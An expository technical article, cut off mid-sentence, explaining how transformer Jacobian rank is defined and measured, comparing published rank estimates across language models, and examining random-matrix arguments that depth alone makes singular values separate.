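# Why Transformer Jacobians Are Low-Rank

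## What a transformer Jacobian is and what low rank means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. It then uses the final layer's output to predict the next token. The Jacobian of a transformer is the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in one of these vectors changes a later one.

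In trained language models, the Jacobian is uneven: a small change in a few directions has a large effect at the end of the network, while changes of the same size in most other directions have a much smaller effect. Researchers call such a Jacobian low-rank, but they disagree about the cause. Some think depth is enough, because a long product of matrices tends to become uneven in this way whatever the matrices are. Others attribute it to the way the layers connect, the softmax function inside attention, or training. Some also suspect that part of the effect comes from how it is measured. The disagreement is harder to resolve because papers use both "Jacobian" and "rank" for several different things.

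### One block and its Jacobian

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking its input from the stream and adding its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feedforward layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted sum of vectors computed from itself and the tokens before it. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A feedforward layer processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, usually about fourfold, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks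 the result to the original width. A normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, usually comes before each layer.

For the derivative, all of this fits into one function. Let h be the stream that enters a block and f(h) whatever the block adds to it. Then the block computes

h + f(h).

The bare h is the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past the block unchanged, and f is the branch. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, write out attention, feedforward layer and normalization in full and arrive at the same form. Differentiating gives the block's Jacobian,

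J = I + R,

where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of the branch. If the branch ignores some direction entirely, a change in that direction still gets through, by way of I.

This form assumes that normalization is applied at the branch input, which makes it part of f. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes this placement as standard today, but the original transformer normalized the stream after the addition. In that design, the block's Jacobian is N(I + R), where N is the Jacobian of the normalization.

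### Singular values, and what happens when blocks stack

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and both rows of the branch Jacobian R are (1, 1). Adding the identity gives J, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the input changes by (1, 1), the skip connection passes on (1, 1) and the branch adds (2, 2), so the output changes by (3, 3), three times as much as the input. The branch adds nothing to an input change of (1, −1), so the output changes by (1, −1) too.

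The stretch factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of J, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are its singular directions. Every matrix sends some set of mutually perpendicular input directions to mutually perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own singular value. In the toy block the input and output directions coincide, but in general the matrix also turns them. Any other push is a mixture of the singular directions. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so it comes out as half of (3, 3) plus half of (1, −1), which is (2, 1).

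A model with a stream of width 4,096 has 4,096 singular values per block, and listing them from largest to smallest gives the spectrum. The largest is the maximum factor by which the block can magnify a tiny change. Determining rank requires the whole spectrum, but work on robustness often uses only the largest value. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), for instance, uses it to measure how sensitive an attention layer is near a given input.

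By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of blocks is the product of the block Jacobians,

(I + R_L) · · · (I + R_2)(I + R_1),

with the first block on the right. Ten copies of the toy block in a row have singular values 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and 1. But follow one toy block with a different one, whose Jacobian has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the product is three times the identity, with singular values 3 and 3. Both blocks have the same spectrum, 3 and 1. They differ only in which direction they stretch. So the spectrum of a deep network depends on how the singular directions of successive blocks line up, and no amount of looking at the spectra of single blocks will settle it.

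### Exact rank and fast decay

In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. By that count, the stack of ten toy blocks has rank 2, although it magnifies one direction 59,049 times as much as the other. When a paper describes a transformer's Jacobian as low-rank, the term almost always means that the singular values fall quickly, rather than that some are exactly zero. This usage requires a numerical measure of how quickly they fall.

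The usual choice is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007) define in *The Effective Rank*. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p ln p, where the shares p₁, p₂, … are the singular values divided by their sum. The effective rank is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 when one singular value is far larger than all the others. Del Giudice (2020), writing about statistical data, describes this type of measure as the number of equal, perpendicular dimensions to which the actual ones are equivalent.

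Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference between exact rank and effective rank with a 4 by 4 matrix that depends on a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9, its singular values are 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01. Its exact rank is 4, as it is for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank is about 1.5.

Papers define effective rank in two ways. Everett follows the original definition, while Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, square the singular values before turning them into shares. They also report a participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of the singular values' fourth powers. Another measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

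Take the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with an entropy of 1.213, so the original effective rank is 3.36. The squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. Their shares give an effective rank of 2.28. The participation ratio is 22² / 274, or 1.77, and the stable rank is 22/16, or 1.38. With a longer tail of small singular values the measures drift much further apart:

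| Measure | Spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 | One singular value of 10, ninety-nine of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 100 |
| Effective rank, unsquared shares | 3.36 | 88.2 |
| Effective rank, squared shares | 2.28 | 19.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1.38 | 2.0 |

The measures always come in this order because each step down the table gives the largest singular values more weight. They tie only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. One could correctly describe the matrix in the right-hand column as having 88 percent of full rank, because of its long tail of singular values, or as having about two dimensions, because a single direction dominates. It therefore makes no sense to compare an effective rank from one paper with a stable rank from another to decide which network has the lower rank.

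All the measures in the table ignore the Jacobian's overall size. A Jacobian that shrinks every direction a thousandfold still has full rank by each measure, so vanishing gradients are a separate problem from low rank.

### Five objects that papers call "the Jacobian"

The single-layer Jacobian J is the derivative of the stream after one block with respect to the stream before it. It describes what that layer does to small changes, but it cannot describe the whole stack, as the two toy blocks showed. Its rank and singular values also depend on whether it includes the identity I, which comes from the skip connection. Aubry and colleagues leave the skip connection out and study R alone. Fernando and Guitchounts compute J and then subtract I, because they argue that the skip connection can hide a very lopsided branch. In the toy example, R has rank one, while J = I + R has rank two, with singular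 values 3 and 1.

Fernando and Guitchounts compute the Jacobian by running the vector of a text's last token through an isolated copy of the block, with no other tokens present. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1. The result is the exact derivative of the block for a lone token, but it omits whatever part of the derivative comes from attention weights shifting between tokens. This omission matters if the softmax is a possible cause of the low rank.

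The cumulative Jacobian is the product of the single-layer Jacobians from some layer to the output. Most claims about end-to-end sensitivity concern this product. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so influence that passes to a later token can never return. The effect of a token's vector on the same token's final vector is therefore exactly the product of the same-token Jacobians, provided each is computed with the block running in its real context. This product does not cover the effect on later tokens. Like any derivative, it holds only for tiny changes, so it may not predict what a large edit to the residual stream does.

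The full-sequence Jacobian includes every token. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) writes it, for N tokens of width D, as an ND by ND matrix made of D by D blocks, one for each pair of tokens. In a language model, the blocks for the influence of later tokens on earlier ones are zero. The skip connection adds its identity only to the diagonal blocks, where a token influences itself, and any influence between different tokens has to pass through attention. Of the five objects, only this one can show how many directions a whole text has. If each of a thousand tokens is sensitive in ten directions of its own, the text has ten thousand directions in total. At a width of 4,096, the matrix for a thousand tokens has about 17 trillion entries, so in practice people study single blocks of it or bound its largest singular value.

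The averaged Jacobian is the mean of the Jacobians over many texts and positions. It became prominent through the Jacobian lens, an interpretability method that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They take the derivative of the final-layer stream at position t′ with respect to the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and average it over t, over all t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts. Their reason for averaging is that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept, and averaging should leave the general part.

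Later papers change the calculation. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) sums over the target positions instead of averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, start the average one token later, which excludes the case t′ = t. The skip connection contributes its identity matrix only in that case, so excluding it could well change the spectrum.

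An average Jacobian shows what a layer's directions do overall, but it is a poor guide to the rank in any one context. Ostrow and colleagues warn that the singular values of a mean can differ greatly from those of the matrices being averaged, and the mean's rank can be either higher or lower than theirs. In two dimensions, for example, the average of a matrix that keeps only the first coordinate and one that keeps only the second is half the identity, which has full rank even though each matrix has rank one. Rank can also fall, since averaging the identity with a matrix that flips the sign of the second coordinate gives a rank-one matrix, although both originals have full rank and equal singular values.

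The detached Jacobian measures something different from the other four. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on one input and then differentiates it while treating the attention weights, the scale factors in the normalization, and the nonlinear part of the activation functions as constants, which leaves a linear function of the input vectors. Unlike an ordinary Jacobian, the resulting matrices reproduce the model's actual output when each is multiplied by its input vector and the products are added. The relative error is about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision.

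A detached Jacobian no longer measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by a gate, the sigmoid of x. At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we hold the gate fixed, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives back 1.762 exactly. The true slope is 1.091, because raising x also opens the gate further. The fixed-gate slope shows how the output came about, while the true slope predicts the effect of a small change in x. Golden states explicitly that the reconstruction holds only at the one input and not in its neighbourhood. A low-rank detached Jacobian therefore means that a few directions are enough to rebuild this output from this input, but it is weaker evidence about how the model responds to change.

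### Neither collapsed representations nor low-rank weights

Research on rank collapse studies a different matrix from the Jacobian, one whose rows are the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If the rows all point the same way, this matrix has rank one and the tokens differ only in scale. *KiteNorm* (2026) tracks this with the average correlation between pairs of token vectors, which tends to 1 as the tokens align. Full collapse is the theoretical extreme. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that actual transformers collapse only partially, with many tokens aligning and others not.

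The rank of the weight matrices is a third quantity. Any of the three can be low on its own:

- Low-rank Jacobian only: a map that keeps the first coordinate of each vector and replaces every other coordinate by its sign. The outputs remain as varied as the pattern of signs, and the weights can be identity matrices, but a small push has an effect in one direction at most.
- Collapsed representations only: a map that adds the same enormous vector to every token. All tokens now point nearly the same way, and the Jacobian is the identity.
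- Low-rank weights only: a block whose branch multiplies the stream by a small matrix of rank one. The skip connection keeps the Jacobian at full rank with an almost flat spectrum, and the tokens stay about as distinct as they were.

Low-rank weights like these are common. Elhage and colleagues note that each attention head works in a subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, within a residual stream that may be thousands wide. A Jacobian can also be close to low rank when the weights have full rank. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) analyses long products of layers with random Gaussian weights, which have full rank with probability one, and finds that the singular values of the product still separate exponentially with depth.

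The difference between Jacobian rank and representation rank matters because trained transformers seem to have low-rank Jacobians without much collapse in their representations. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) measures the effective rank of token vectors in pretrained models and finds that transformers, on average, still have 87.3 percent of their peak token diversity at the output layer. Yet models of the same general type have Jacobians with steeply falling spectra. An argument that explains why tokens become alike therefore does not necessarily explain why the Jacobian is low-rank, so Everett measures the two separately.

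### Why interpretability researchers care

If a few directions carry most of a model's sensitivity, researchers can focus on those directions to understand the model or change its behaviour. The Jacobian lens can be used for both. Multiplying an activation by the averaged Jacobian and then by the model's output matrix gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. Swapping the activation's components along two of these word directions edits it. Golden decodes the leading singular directions of detached Jacobians into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words include "bridge" and "Marin". In pilot tests, a matrix taken from the phrase "The Golden Gate" steered unrelated sentences towards the bridge. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into simpler features), splits the stream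 of the small open model Gemma-2-2B into "live" directions, which have large singular values, and "quiet" ones, which have little effect on the output.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large singular value in the averaged Jacobian may account for arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance in the activations, so one cannot find such directions just by looking for where activations vary most. They cite a consistent finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the part of an activation the lens picks out never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance.

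## How fast the singular values fall in trained models

Published estimates of how many directions matter in a trained language model range from about one to about two thousand. Much of that range comes from measuring different matrices in different ways, so a rank figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model, matrix, text and formula used.

### From one block to the whole stack

The most direct figures come from Fernando and Guitchounts, who differentiated every block of three open models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each have 32 blocks and a residual stream of width 4,096, while Gemma 4 E4B has 42 blocks and a width of 2,560. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and saved the last token's vector as it entered each block. Differentiating each block at its saved vectors gives 1,000 Jacobians per block. The block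 receives only the last token's vector, though that vector carries the context of the whole passage.

The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the block Jacobians, built up here by starting from the last block and adding earlier ones. At each step, the effective rank is computed from the squared singular values. In Llama, it falls from about 436 for the last block alone to 6.7 for all 32 blocks, which is 0.16 percent of the residual stream's width. For Gemma's 42 blocks it is 5.9, or 0.23 percent of the width. For OLMo it is about 42 at the end of pretraining, or 1 percent of the width, far below its value before training.

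The effective rank of 436 for the Llama block is a minimum, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the largest 512 singular values for Llama to save computation. This cutoff meant that no Llama figure could exceed 512, and restoring the missing values could only raise the effective rank. Elsewhere in the paper, they report participation ratios from 9 to 1,860 for single blocks, without saying which models or layers the extremes belong to. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank computed from squared singular values, so at least one block must have an effective rank of 1,860 or more. The block with a participation ratio of 9 has very uneven singular values even before its Jacobian is multiplied by any others.

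Discarding small singular values could also have distorted the figures for whole stacks, but it appears to have made little difference for Gemma. The main figure of 5.9 uses all the singular values, and an appendix that keeps only 512 gives 5.92. The main text doesn't specify whether the product uses the Jacobians of one passage at a time or the mean Jacobian of each block. The appendix explicitly uses means, and for the unmodified models it gives 7.12 for Llama, 55.5 for OLMo and 5.92 for Gemma. The close match for Gemma suggests that the main text uses means too, as does the paper's use of a single rank per stack, with no spread across passages.

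If that is right, 6.7 is the effective rank of a product of averages. This product is not the network's derivative on any actual passage. It is also not the average of those derivatives, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. OLMo's two values, 42 and 55.5, show roughly how much the details of the calculation can change the result. The main text builds the product from the last block backwards, and the appendix builds it from the first block forwards. For OLMo, both drop small singular values along the way, and this combined with the different order may explain the whole gap.

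The singular values of single blocks are uneven in a different way from those of the whole stack, where a handful are far larger than all the others. Fernando and Guitchounts report each block's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama it is around a million in the first five blocks, between a hundred and a thousand in the next fifteen, and between a hundred thousand and a million in the last twelve. Condition numbers this high don't imply extremely low rank, because one almost flattened direction is enough to produce them. In all three trained models the largest singular value stays fairly steady through the middle and late blocks, while the smallest collapses towards the end. Llama's last block, where the condition number is very high, still has an effective rank of at least 436.

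The rank also falls unevenly across the layers, most steeply when the product reaches the early blocks. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute this to the large eigenvalues of those blocks, which amplify a few directions much more than the rest. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Across Llama's 32 blocks, the correlation between the size of a block's largest eigenvalue and the effective rank is −0.33 (p = 0.06). If the block with a participation ratio of 9 is one of the early ones, a few blocks may account for much of the loss of rank.

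They also conclude that the bottleneck "bounds from above" the number of independent features that can travel from the embedding to the output, but the measurement doesn't establish this. An effective rank of 6.7 means that most of the squared gain lies in a few directions. A change along the hundredth direction still reaches the output, with a smaller gain, and could matter as much as a change along the first if activations vary widely along the hundredth.

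### The matrix that rebuilds one output

The singular values also fall steeply in the detached Jacobian, which reproduces a model's output on one input instead of describing its response to small changes. Golden found this in every model tested from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The detached Jacobian has one matrix for each input token, and the entries of each matrix depend on the entire prompt. In all of these models, the matrix for the marker at the start of the text has the largest singular values.

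Golden tracks the stable rank through the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, whose stream has a width of 3,072. The stable rank of the transform from the embeddings to a given layer falls steadily with depth. It also falls for the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. Golden plots these values, and Fernando and Guitchounts put them at about 1 to 3. The stable rank of individual layers instead has a large peak near the end of the network.

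Fernando and Guitchounts call the agreement strong evidence that the narrowing is a real property of transformers. It is some evidence, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Golden's matrices include the other tokens in the prompt and the attention weights the model used, which the single-token Jacobians lack. But the two sets of numbers use different measures of rank, so they can't be compared directly. The earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, has a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank, computed from squares, of almost 20. Golden's matrices could therefore have flatter spectra than the Llama stack and still produce the smaller figure.

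The leading singular directions are interpretable, so they are unlikely to be numerical artifacts. The input directions include words from the prompt and others with no obvious connection to it. The output directions decode to plausible next words. For Llama 3.2 3B, which predicts "most", the top output directions include "most" and "one". For Llama 3.1 8B, which predicts "Golden", the early layers decode to nothing intelligible, and later layers decode to general words about bridges, then to places around San Francisco, and finally to "Golden". For Qwen 3 8B, the layers decode to road and engineering terms before they decode to "only".

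Golden infers that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the model's whole computation for that prompt. This holds unless the token embeddings lie mostly along directions with small singular values, since each direction's contribution to the output is its singular value times the embedding's component along it. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the journal version of the work, also describes the structure as low-dimensional. However, the directions depend on the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token added to the text changes the matrix for the first token. Even if every prompt used only two or three directions, the model could use thousands across all prompts.

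### Averages over many texts

The averaged Jacobian, which pools many texts, is the core of the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For an activation h at layer ℓ, with J_ℓ for the averaged Jacobian and W_U for the model's output matrix, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than stream dimensions, so these directions may well span the entire stream.

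In the paper, about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. This number is not a rank, because the 25 directions change from one activation to the next, and a Jacobian with a perfectly flat spectrum could show the same pattern. The paper's "J-space" is accordingly a set of sparse combinations of token directions and involves no cut-off in the singular values.

Two of its results still bear on how uneven the sensitivity is. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each concept's vector into a part made of up to 16 token directions, which held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They then made edits of equal size along each part. Edits along the token directions brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the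 remainder. These edits were large, so the result extends the idea of uneven sensitivity beyond tiny changes. It is limited evidence about singular values, because the vectors were split using token directions rather than singular directions.

The second concerns the logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to the activation, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ more in earlier ones. The identity's singular values are all equal, so one would expect this pattern if the averaged Jacobian's singular values are nearly equal close to the output and become more uneven as it crosses more layers. This evidence is indirect, since quite different matrices can rank words in a similar order.

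*Shaped SAEs* plots the singular values of the Jacobian from layer 12 to the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks and a stream of width 2,304. The Jacobian is averaged over 1,000 prompts cut to 64 tokens. The singular values fall rapidly, and the paper concludes that a small number of directions carry most of the gain. But it discards only 768 directions as "quiet" and keeps the other 1,536, two thirds of the total, as "live". It keeps the same fraction for GPT-2 Small, 512 of 768 directions.

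The researchers chose to keep 1,536 directions; the number is not an estimate of rank. They tried 768, 1,152, 1,536 and 1,792, each time deleting the other directions from the activations and training simple classifiers on what remained. On a benchmark of 36 classification tasks, these classifiers did better at all four settings than ones trained on the original activations. On a second benchmark of 113 datasets, they did about as well at layer 12 and slightly better at layer 20. By this test, 768 directions, a third of the total, would have been enough.

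A harder test deletes the directions with the smallest average gain and runs the rest of the model. The paper scores the result on a scale where 0 percent is the loss with the activation set to zero and 100 percent is the loss of the intact model. With 1,536 directions left, Gemma-2-2B scores 95 percent at layer 12 and 92 percent at layer 20. Deleting the other third of the stream therefore lowers the score by 5 to 8 percentage points, so those directions still affect the loss. The paper notes that a direction with low average gain may still matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers. The lower score at layer 20 is also consistent with a flatter spectrum closer to the output, where deleting the same number of directions would have a larger effect, but two layers are too few to establish a trend.

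### An estimate close to the full width

The largest figure comes from Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*. They start with the Jacobian J of the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, with respect to the stream at one layer. They then define the causal dimensionality of that layer as

κ = effective rank of E[JᵀJ],

where E is the average over texts. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squared singular values of J, so for a single text κ is the same effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts use. With many texts, averaging the squares prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, as they can when one averages the Jacobians themselves. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the model and layer whose spectrum falls so rapidly in *Shaped SAEs*, they estimate κ at about 1,990 out of 2,304.

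They reach this estimate with sparse autoencoders, because computing the matrix would take about 2,300 backward passes per text, which they regard as intractable at scale. They use autoencoders of seven widths, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, and 200 prompts. For every feature they calculate an attribution score, a first-order approximation of how much the model's output depends on it. They set a threshold that the top 2 percent of features pass in the narrowest autoencoder, then count the features that pass the same threshold in the wider ones. From narrowest to widest, the counts are 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. They fit a saturating curve to the last four counts and take the height of its plateau as κ.

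There is little reason to trust the plateau. The count nearly doubles when the width doubles between the two widest autoencoders, so the data show no levelling off, and the plateau's height depends on the curve Sarkar and Deka chose to fit. Their bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although κ cannot exceed 2,304. A count of features is also not a count of dimensions, since several features can point in the same direction. In another sweep, where the number of active features per token varied between autoencoders, the count reached 28,801, more than twelve times the width of the stream.

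Sarkar and Deka call 1,990 an order-of-magnitude figure and report the checks that failed. They had required in advance that the count grow less than tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did so for only three. In a synthetic model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs. Sarkar and Deka also report a participation ratio of about 280, but they compute it from the attribution scores, not from singular values, so it can't be used to check the 1,990.

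The paper shows less about layers and model size than its abstract suggests. It resets the threshold for each layer and model, so the count had to be 328, or 2 percent of 16,384, every time. It is therefore the same at all eight depths examined and in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The more substantial finding is that the attribution scores have a similar distribution in the two models. When the larger model's threshold is applied to the smaller one, 336 features pass. This is evidence about the features of two autoencoders and does not settle whether κ itself changes with model size.

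A direct measurement seems feasible. *Shaped SAEs* computed an averaged Jacobian for the same model over 1,000 prompts, using about as many backward passes per prompt as this measurement would need.

### Why seven directions and two thirds of them are compatible

The 6.7 for Llama measures how concentrated the squared gain is, whereas the 1,536 for Gemma-2-2B is a chosen cutoff, so one spectrum can fit both. Suppose the matrix for a stream of width 2,304 has singular values proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/2,304. Its effective rank computed from squares is 5.1, and the first seven directions hold 92 percent of the sum of squares. Cutting the list at 1,536 removes about 0.01 percent of that sum. Computed from unsquared values, however, the effective rank is 303 because the tail is so long. Five directions are enough to describe where the gain is concentrated, but someone who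 wants the model to keep working will keep a good part of the tail.

The two matrices also differ in the layers and tokens they cover. The Llama product covers all 32 blocks and measures one token's effect on itself, while the Gemma-2-2B matrix starts at layer 12 of 26 and includes effects on later tokens.

The formula cannot explain Sarkar and Deka's 1,990, since the same formula gives 6.7, but pooling could. Suppose there are 300 kinds of text, and for each the model is equally sensitive in seven directions of its own, with all the directions perpendicular. The effective rank is 7 for any one text, but the average of JᵀJ has 2,100 equal eigenvalues, so κ is 2,100. Real models are surely less tidy, but a κ near the full width, even if a direct measurement confirmed it, would still be consistent with very low rank on every single text.

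An explanation must first account for the shape of the decay, in which a few large singular values are followed by a long tail of small but nonzero ones. The decay also gets steeper as a matrix spans more layers, and in Llama most of the loss of effective rank comes when the product reaches the early blocks. Llama and OLMo have the same depth and width, but their effective ranks differ by a factor of six, so depth and width alone do not determine effective rank. The decay also differs greatly between products over one token, matrices that rebuild one output, and averages over many texts, so an explanation for one kind of matrix may not hold for another.

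| Source | Model and width | Matrix | Text | Rank measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | Last block only | 1,000 WikiText-2 passages, last token | Effective rank, squared shares, top 512 values | 436 |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | Product of all 32 blocks | Same | Same | 6.7 |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | OLMo 3 7B, 4,096 | Product of all 32 blocks | Same | Same | About 42 |
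| Fernando and Guitchounts | Gemma 4 E4B, 2,560 | Product of all 42 blocks | Same | Effective rank, squared shares, all values | 5.9 |
| Golden | Llama 3.2 3B, 3,072 | Detached Jacobian, embeddings to each layer | One prompt | Stable rank | Falls with depth; about 1 to 3 according to Fernando and Guitchounts |
| *Shaped SAEs* | Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 | Averaged Jacobian, layer 12 to final layer | 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens | None; plotted spectrum | Rapid decay; 1,536 directions kept by choice |
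| Sarkar and Deka | Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 | Average of JᵀJ, layer 12 to logits | 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens | Effective rank, squared shares, estimated from feature counts | About 1,990 (interval 545 to 5,130) |

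## The view that depth alone separates the singular values

The simplest explanation for the low rank is depth. If one multiplies enough unrelated matrices, the product will stretch a few directions far more than the rest, even without training. On this view, one should expect a deep network to have a low-rank Jacobian. The lay summary of *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* takes this position, attributing a deep network's low rank to its architecture, "namely its depth".

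### Why a product of random matrices becomes uneven

An n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1/n preserves the squared length of every vector on average. It therefore favours no direction in advance. But a product of many such matrices stretches some directions much more than others.

Suppose a random n × n matrix acts on a set of perpendicular unit vectors. The first output has n independent coordinates and an average squared length of 1. The second output lies partly along the first, and only its perpendicular part contributes to the area of the parallelogram the two span. That part has n − 1 independent coordinates, so its average squared length is (n − 1)/n. The part of the third output perpendicular to the first two has an average squared length of (n − 2)/n, and the pattern continues down to 1/n for the last output.

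Each further matrix has the same effect, and the factors multiply, so after L layers the kth direction has shrunk relative to the first by a factor of roughly ((n − k + 1)/n)^(L/2).

To turn this into a statement about singular values, we must show that the choice of starting vectors hardly matters. Hanin and Jiang (2025) do this in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* by comparing two volumes. The first is the volume that k fixed starting vectors span after L layers. The second is the largest volume that any k perpendicular unit vectors could span after those layers, which equals the product of the k largest singular values. Almost any starting vectors have some component along the most stretched directions, and in a long product that component outgrows the others. The two volumes therefore grow at nearly the same rate per layer.

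The long-run growth rate of a singular value is called its Lyapunov exponent. For the kth singular value s_k of a product of L matrices, it is

γ_k = the limit of (1/L) ln s_k as L grows.

If two Lyapunov exponents differ even slightly, the ratio between their singular values grows exponentially with depth. For 2 by 2 Gaussian matrices, the difference is exactly ln 2, so the ratio typically doubles with every layer.

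Hanin and Jiang trace the mathematics to work by Furstenberg and Kesten in 1960 and to Oseledets's 1968 multiplicative ergodic theorem, which guarantees that such growth rates exist under mild conditions. Newman calculated the exponents for Gaussian matrices in 1986.

### Random gates and distinct exponents

A neural network also applies an activation function between its weight matrices. One such function, ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so its derivative is always 1 or 0. For any one input, the Jacobian is therefore a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices, called gates, between them. A gate's diagonal entries are 1 for units that pass their input through and 0 for the rest.

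Theorem 5.3 of *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* covers a random version of this product. Each layer is a Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance σ², followed by n gates that are each open with probability p. In an infinitely long product, some layer would eventually have every gate closed, making the whole product zero, so each layer's gates are redrawn until at least r are open. Under this condition, the r largest singular values have distinct exponents γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γ_r, and the remaining singular values vanish faster than any exponential.

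The exponents have a closed form. If T is the number of open gates in a layer,

γ_i = ln(√2 σ) + ½ E[ψ((T − i + 1)/2)],

where E is the average over T, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. Replacing ψ with the logarithm gives γ_i ≈ ½ E[ln(σ²(T − i + 1))]. This is the geometric argument again, with T available dimensions instead of n. Changing σ shifts all the exponents equally, so it affects the size of the Jacobian and has no effect on its rank.

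Real networks have finite depth, and the theorem includes a first correction for this:

E[(1/L) ln s_i] = γ_i + (d_i − d_{i−1})/L + smaller terms.

Here d_i is the average of −ln |det Ω_i|, where Ω_i is the top-left i by i block of a random orthogonal matrix, and d₀ is 0. The printed theorem has the sign of the correction reversed, but the proof in the appendix gives the version above. The largest singular value is at least the factor by which the product stretches any fixed vector, and the logarithm of that factor averages exactly Lγ₁, so the correction to the largest singular value can't be negative, which is consistent with the proof.

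For 2 by 2 matrices with every gate open, the correction adds ln 2 to the logarithm of the larger singular value and subtracts ln 2 from the logarithm of the smaller. After ten layers, the exponents alone would give a typical ratio between the two values of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The correction raises it to about 2¹², or 4,096.

The paper's experiments use width 128 and up to 100 layers. At initialization, the logarithms of the singular values change almost linearly with depth, as the theorem predicts. The proof leaves out one step. The standard existence theorem requires invertible matrices, and those of gated layers are not invertible. The paper reports that the textbook argument still works but doesn't write out the adaptation. The model also simplifies real networks. It has no skip connections, and its gates are independent of the weights, whereas a real ReLU's gate depends on the weights and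 the input.

### Thirty-two Gaussian matrices of width 4,096

Theorem 5.3 holds the width n fixed while the depth L grows without limit. Language models are much wider than they are deep, with thousands of dimensions and only dozens of layers. A different calculation applies when n is much larger than L, and it still predicts a large loss of rank.

Let x stand for a squared singular value. The participation ratio of an n by n matrix is then

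n × (mean of x)² / (mean of x²).

The identity matrix has x = 1 throughout, so the means of x and x² both start at 1. Multiplying by an independent Gaussian matrix keeps the mean of x at 1 on average and, when n is large, adds 1 to the mean of x². After L matrices the mean of x² is L + 1, so the participation ratio is about n/(L + 1). A product of 32 matrices of width 4,096 has a participation ratio of about 124 (4,096/33).

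The random-matrix literature confirms the formula. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, study products of L Gaussian matrices and give the mean of xᵐ, for large n, as the Fuss–Catalan number

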